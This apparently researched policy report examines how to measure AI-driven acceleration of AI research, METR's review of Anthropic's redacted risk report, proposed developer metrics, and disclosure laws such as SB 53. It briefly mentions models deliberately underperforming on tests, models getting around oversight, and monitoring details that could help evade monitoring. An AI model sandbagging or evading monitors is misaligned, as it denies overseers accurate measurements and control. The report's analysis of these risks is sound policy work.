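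METR's benchmark results are weaker evidence about "overall capabilities", because models might improve twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but much more slowly at judging an unclear result or choosing what to investigate. METR says it is uncertain how its benchmark findings relate to broader real-world capability.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's main assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

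About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic gave another estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Mowshowitz, it was a speed-up of at least 1.5. This is compatible with both the August statement and METR's result, since "at least 1.5" and "less than 2" allow almost any value in the range under discussion. A reader of only the public documents could have inferred a substantial acceleration without knowing how close it was to the threshold.

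METR had raised a related problem in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, writing that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. By August, Anthropic was addressing that possibility, but it kept the most informative figures in the private version. Outsiders learned of the 1.97 estimate on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July date of the models under review. Anthropic had the estimate but published a vaguer statement, so the delay was not due to training or release.

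### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can check the benchmark trend more easily than METR's explanation for it. A table in METR's report lists evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this evidence would show where research gains were lost or delayed. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress could show whether Anthropic was finding compute multipliers faster before those improvements reached a finished model.

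Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

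That defence is plausible for details of training methods, but less so for a simple ratio such as 1.97. Competitors could learn from it how well Anthropic is doing, but not how to copy it. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it could share only part of its evidence and that the full evidence makes a stronger case. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain. So although more data would help outsiders test the 80% estimate, they might still disagree about it.

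The redactions could bias the public version in either direction. If Anthropic removed its most successful methods, readers may underestimate how fast its research is improving. They may overestimate AI's part in the acceleration if Anthropic removed evidence that hiring or a new training technique caused much of it. At least one redaction does hide a non-AI factor, which a researcher considered the best explanation.

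Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence when it expects to reach its own acceleration threshold soon. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the inspection at all. But he thinks Congress should obtain the full report, and he supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

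## Proposed measures of acceleration: which would show a gain sooner

METR's inspection covered one company at one point in time. Regular reports from every developer would let outsiders follow changes as they happened, if the developers measured the right things. Two papers from early 2026 propose what to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard report on the models a developer uses internally. It focuses on dangers such as sabotage and theft, but includes several of the 14 metrics as evidence of what a model can do.

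### What developers would measure

The table gives the metrics that bear most directly on the pace of research.

| Metric | Who would collect it | Weakness the paper admits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Developers, reporting to governments | Also rises with larger training runs or chip prices |
| Division of compute between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Developers; outsiders could make rough estimates | Companies may classify the same work differently |
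| Number and seniority of researchers | Developers; outsiders, from public profiles | Also depends on funding and the job market |
| How researchers spend their time | Developers, with tracking software from third parties | Misses thinking done away from a screen |
| Staff estimates of their productivity gains | Developers, with surveys designed by third parties | Subjective |
| Defects in AI-generated code and analysis | Developers | People disagree on what counts as a defect |
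| Tests on research tasks, including comparisons with people | Developers and research organisations | Real research is messier than the tests |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability | Developers | Does not separate better methods from larger scale |

The remaining metrics mostly concern oversight, such as how often AI takes part in major decisions and which actions it may take without approval.

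Delaney and colleagues also suggest that a developer could compare the compute it spends on experiments designed and coded by AI with the compute it spends on those designed by people. It could also report what fraction of the software tasks in its own codebase a model can complete. They concede that this fraction is hard to define, because someone has to decide how to weight the tasks and how much human review a task can involve and still count as the model's own work.

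Developers would collect most of these figures themselves, and outsiders would struggle to verify them. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They also warn that many of the metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened.

### From AI use to public scores

How long a metric lags depends on which stage of the research process it measures. Suppose a developer's staff get a much better model in January. They use it to find improved training methods, which go into a core training run in May. Staff receive the resulting model in August, and the public gets it in December.

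| Measure | First change | Explanation it can best test |
|---|---|---|
| AI use per researcher | January | Overstated gain, if use is low |
| Code and experiments | February | Absorbed or overstated gain |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | April | Absorbed gain |
| Internal capability index | August | Absorbed gain; unreleased gain, when compared with public scores |
| Public capability index | December | Unreleased gain, when compared with internal scores |

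Researchers' use of AI changes almost a year before public benchmark scores do, but it is the weakest evidence that models are improving faster. If researchers hardly used AI, a large reported labour uplift could not be right. Heavy use is compatible with a real gain or a wasted one, and staff can easily increase it if managers reward it.

Spending figures are also easy to misread. If a developer spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on compute, compute makes up 70% of the total. Buying another $500 million of compute for a single training run raises that share to 80%, even though AI does no more of the research. The split of compute between internal agents and customers is more useful. If only the internal part doubles, the company has probably handed more work to AI, whereas if both parts double, it may simply have grown.

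A falling number of researchers could also be a sign of automation, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until AI can do the whole job. A developer might therefore hire more people while AI takes over more of their work.

Comparing counts of code and experiments is the best way to detect absorption. If the amount of code rises steeply but the number of experiments does not, either something between coding and running experiments is slowing the work or much of the code was unnecessary. Records of how researchers spend their time could help show which. Suppose a researcher's coding falls from 20 hours a week to 5, while checking AI's work rises from 2 hours to 12. She has saved 5 hours, but a survey question about coding alone would have suggested 15. Counts are easy to inflate, however, because a team can split one experiment into several or let agents repeat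 the same run.

Measures of activity can also miss the point at which automation speeds up research most. Chan and colleagues describe a developer whose AI does nearly all research tasks but still waits for people to set the direction. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI then does the last 10% ten times as fast too, the whole project goes ten times as fast. The pace nearly doubles, although the automated share rises by only ten percentage points.

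The compute needed for a fixed capability is closer to what outsiders want to know. A developer can estimate it from small training runs, before any new flagship model exists. If this measure improves faster but the internal index does not, better methods exist but have not yet improved the main models. To make the estimate, the developer may have to train models it will never use, though Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by concentrating on post-training.

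The proposed metric is a yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed, which makes an acceleration look smaller than it is. When efficiency triples in a year, the compute needed falls by 67%. If the pace doubles, efficiency rises ninefold and the compute needed falls by 89%. A reader might take the change from 67% to 89% for a speedup of a third instead of a doubling.

The metric can also rise without a new method, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer that only trained bigger models could therefore report growing efficiency gains from an old idea. Efficiency gains also don't guarantee better models.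 The compute needed to score 50% on a test may fall every year while the best score stays at 75%.

An internal index measures the models themselves, so it comes closest to measuring research acceleration. But the developer chooses the benchmarks and can train for them, which could make the scores too high. Delaney and colleagues note that scores could also be too low if a model deliberately does badly on a test.

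Public scores are the last to show a gain, but they are a useful check on the other measures because outsiders can collect them without a developer's permission. If public scores start improving faster, that is evidence that at least part of a gain has reached released models, whatever caused it. A steady trend alone doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

### Three measures read together

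In a hypothetical example, a developer's researchers use four times as much AI as a year ago, but each still runs about 20 experiments a month. The company's internal index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 22.5.

| Measure | What it would suggest alone |
|---|---|
| AI use up fourfold | A large labour uplift |
| Experiments per researcher unchanged | No gain, or one absorbed by a shortage of compute |
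| Internal index rising 1.5 times as fast | A real acceleration of unknown cause |

Together, these results suggest that the developer's progress has accelerated, but not because each researcher runs more experiments. The experiments may have become more informative, or the developer may have hired more researchers or trained its models with more compute. AI use alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since it could have risen fourfold under any of them.

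Knowing how fast the developer's training compute and research staff have grown would narrow the choice of explanations. In public data, 2.7 times as much training compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 index points. At that rate, the extra 7.5 points a year are equivalent to about 3.1 times as much compute. If the developer's training compute used to triple every year and now grows ninefold, the faster growth in compute explains almost all of the acceleration. If the research staff has doubled, the total number of experiments has doubled too, although the number per researcher has not changed.

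If training compute and staff have both kept to their old trends, better methods must have supplied the extra 7.5 points. If methods used to account for half of the 15 points, they now contribute 15 points instead of 7.5, so each experiment yields twice as much progress on average. AI may have helped researchers choose better experiments, or each experiment may have had more compute. Knowing how compute was divided would help to show which.

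If the index had kept rising by 15 points a year, the same AI use and number of experiments would have suggested that the gain was absorbed or overstated. If the index accelerated but public scores were still rising at the old rate well over a year later, the company would almost certainly be holding back better models.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, passed in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its central requirement is that large developers write, follow and publish a framework for handling specified high-risk situations. Delaney and colleagues say the framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, then report on the risks of internal use every three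 months or on another reasonable schedule.

These reports do not go to the public. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a confidential channel for them, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The bill also exempts them from public-records requests, according to its official digest, reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within one day if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, and must state whether internal use was involved.

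SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's plan and largely lets the developer decide what its reports contain. Because the reports concern catastrophic risk, a developer could probably comply without reporting its labour uplift, how many experiments it runs or how its unreleased models score. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that California will still need to respond to recursive self-improvement.

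The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring information about research. It binds only the companies that sign it, though others must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code does not require them to measure how much faster research has become. They must also assess a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The AI Act does not specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

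Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer send a regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days whenever a new internal model significantly undermines its previous argument for safety, with quarterly reports as a backstop. If the 14 days had run from when Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a regulator would have received a report by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public heard of the model. On a purely quarterly schedule, the report could have arrived after the announcement. Delaney and colleagues add that the usefulness of such reports is limited by the regulator's ability to assess them.

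California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) includes recommendations for independent testing during training and development and for transparency about automated AI research. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. These are proposals, but the governor has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

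### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these figures from competitors. Anthropic's reason for its redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, applies most clearly to the division of compute. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. A rival that learned where a successful developer had moved its chips could copy the decision without running the experiments behind it. Even a ratio alone could help a little, since a company has more reason to look for much better methods if it knows a competitor has found them. People who want AI progress to slow down therefore also have reason to be cautious about disclosure.

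Security is a separate reason to keep some information confidential. Details of how a company monitors its models could help a dishonest employee evade the monitoring, so Delaney and colleagues would put those details in a confidential annex for regulators. They also suggest considering whether a misbehaving AI system might read what a company publishes.

Neither reason applies to every measure. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of staff surveys as low and that of compute efficiency improvements as low to moderate, partly because a leading company may want to advertise such improvements. Anthropic nevertheless redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, while OpenAI has published its own capability index and counts of experiments. Naam wants developers to compete on openness in a "race to the top". According to an updated review by METR (2026), Anthropic already had internal tests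 of research ability and was monitoring itself for signs of acceleration by the time of its February 2026 risk report. At least some of what outsiders want would therefore require no new measurement.

Delayed publication would protect methods that rivals are likely to discover soon anyway, but it would give outsiders much less warning. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. A developer gaining 29 points a year would gain almost 9 points in that time. With a release lag of four months, internal scores published four months late would come out at about the same time as the models. Outsiders would learn more about the causes of an acceleration, but they would find out hardly any sooner that it had happened.

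Aggregate figures could be published promptly without identifying any company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. METR (2025) similarly planned to combine its assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry. But an average can hide a large gain at a single developer, which is the most important case. If one of four developers doubles its pace and the others do not change, the average rises by only 25%. With so few companies, a total also doesn't keep the figures fully secret, since each company can subtract its own to find the combined figure for the rest.

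Companies can also weaken an aggregate by leaving it. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the process, including a "silent exit option" for participants. A developer would have most reason to leave this way when its figures were alarming. The public version also omits some details that supported METR's main claims, without explicitly noting the omissions.

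Confidential inspection preserves the most detail. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An inspector with this access could compare AI use, experiments and internal scores at one company without revealing them to other companies. But confidentiality also limits how many people can check the inspector's reasoning, and a company that grants access voluntarily can later refuse it.

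An inspector with a legal right of access would depend less on the company's goodwill. California's new auditors might eventually fill that role, but SB 813 and AB 1405 concern whether AI systems are safe and comply with state law. Measuring how fast a developer's research is accelerating would probably require a further mandate, similar to the November recommendations.
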